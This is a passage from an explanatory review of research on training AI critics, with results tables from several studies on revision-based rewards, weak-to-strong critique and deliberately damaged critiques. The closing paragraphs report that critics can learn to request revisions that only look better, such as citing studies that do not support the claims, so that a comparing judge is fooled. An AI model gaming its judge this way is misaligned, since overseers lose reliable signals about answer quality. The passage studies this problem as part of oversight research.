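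Most of the differences between rewards are small. The published margins of error come from running each trained model three times, so they don't show how much the results would change if the team repeated the training. The revision-only reward had only three possible values, so some of the joint score's advantage may come from its finer scale.

On 35 of 50 prompts, human readers preferred texts from the author trained with the joint-score critic to texts from the author trained with the larger, untrained critic. They preferred the second author's texts on 7. This is good evidence that training the critic on the joint score helps, but the readers didn't compare the three rewards.

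The team also tested how much of the gain came from the critique. Asking the author to revise without a critique raised its score by 0.97 points, and giving it a critique written for a different text raised it by 0.55. So about a third of the joint-score critic's 2.78-point gain, and about half of the gain from the other two trained critics, might have come from a second attempt alone. The remaining gain is substantial and depended on the critique matching the text.

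### A weak critic and a stronger author

A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model criticise an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself, but the larger model's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00% after revision, which seems promising for scalable oversight.

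The author solved 43 of the 60 problems before revising and 45 after. With so few problems and no control in which the author revised without a critique, the two extra solutions could easily come from chance or from the second attempt.

Jin and colleagues ran more informative controls with another pair of models, on graduate-level science questions and instruction-following tests. They took 16 answers to each question and gave all of them the same critique, chosen either at random or because it had previously led the author to replace a right answer with a wrong one (where one existed). The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was correct.

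| Critique | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| Separate critique for each answer | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| One random critique for all answers | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| One harmful critique for all answers | 83.33% | 87.99% |

On science questions, the harmful critique eliminated the gain, so the critique's content seems to have mattered. On instruction-following, though, the harmful critique still produced almost four fifths of the gain, which suggests that most of the gain came simply from revising. A reward based on revisions would have rewarded many of those harmful critiques.

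The team then trained the author to answer without a critique as it would after a useful one. Its accuracy on 121 new science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but ended at 39.3%. The team kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so the training required questions with known answers.

### Damaging critiques on purpose

Removing the qualities of a critique one at a time is a more controlled way to learn which ones matter. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, did this with critiques of AI-written video captions. Trained annotators wrote a critique of each caption, a model revised the caption, and the annotators corrected the critique until the revision was accurate. For example, one caption described a diver's legs as bent, and the critique said that they stayed straight throughout the dive.

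The researchers then had AI models damage the finished critiques, trained a captioning model on each version and compared the results. The caption score measures shared word sequences with a reference caption. The last column shows how often the trained model recognised the better of two captions, where guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Better caption recognised |
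|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Not constructive: says what is wrong but not how to fix it | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Incomplete: one correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate: one detail false | 12.1 | 47.1% |

All three kinds of damage made the results worse, and inaccuracy had the largest effect. A model trained on captions alone, with no critiques or preference labels, had a caption score of 12.0, so the inaccurate critiques did almost nothing to improve captioning.

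The ranking of the three qualities is less certain, because the experiment didn't damage them equally. When a critique made only one point, the "incomplete" version often said that the caption needed no changes, which made it inaccurate too. The experiment also measured what models learned from thousands of critiques, so it doesn't show how much one bad critique harms one revised caption.

Cen and colleagues estimate that about half of the critiques in OpenAI's 2022 dataset don't explain how to fix the problem. One critique said only that an answer about a cricketer's age was incorrect. That could be enough for a supervisor deciding whether to trust the answer, but the answer's author would still have to find the right age. A grade based on revisions would probably undervalue such critiques.

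### Somebody still has to judge the revision

The most serious objection is that this method replaces judging the critique with judging another answer. Most of these experiments used an answer key to judge that answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply when no rule can check the answers, and Xu and colleagues also limit theirs to questions with clear answers. A critic trained on checkable questions might still be useful on others.

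The best reply to the objection is that comparing two versions may be easier than judging either one on its own. If the critique is that a total in a 50-page report is wrong, and the revision changes only that number, the judge can add up the column without knowing whether the rest of the report is sound.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for grading critiques by the revisions they produce. For each critique, an AI judge compared five revised answers with the original, and the critic's reward was the share of revisions the judge preferred, with ties counted as half. The researchers trained a second critic on the same judge's preferences between critiques. Neither method used an answer key in training, but the researchers used one to test the revised answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, revisions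 were correct 58.1% of the time with the untrained critic, 60.8% with the critic trained on preferences between critiques, and 71.0% with the critic trained on revisions.

The judge in that experiment was larger than any of the author models. But the results were about as good when the 8-billion-parameter critic model also judged the revisions, so the method doesn't seem to need a much stronger judge. It's less clear whether a judge much weaker than the author model would do as well.

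How much human readers liked a critique was also a poor guide to how much they liked the revision it produced. They preferred critiques from the revision-trained critic to critiques from the critic trained on preferences between critiques by 38.0% to 29.5%, and they preferred the resulting revisions by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%.

A comparison can't show that the better version is good enough. If both versions of the report rest on the same faulty assumption, the judge can correctly prefer the revision without noticing the assumption. And if the reward depends only on which version wins, a critic that finds one of ten flaws can get the same reward as one that finds six.

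The judge may also prefer a revision that only looks better, and critics can learn to ask for such changes. In one example from Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, a critic asked for named recent studies in a report on quantum computing. The author added them, but the claims citing them were still poorly supported. A judge who compared the two versions without looking up the studies might well have preferred the revision.
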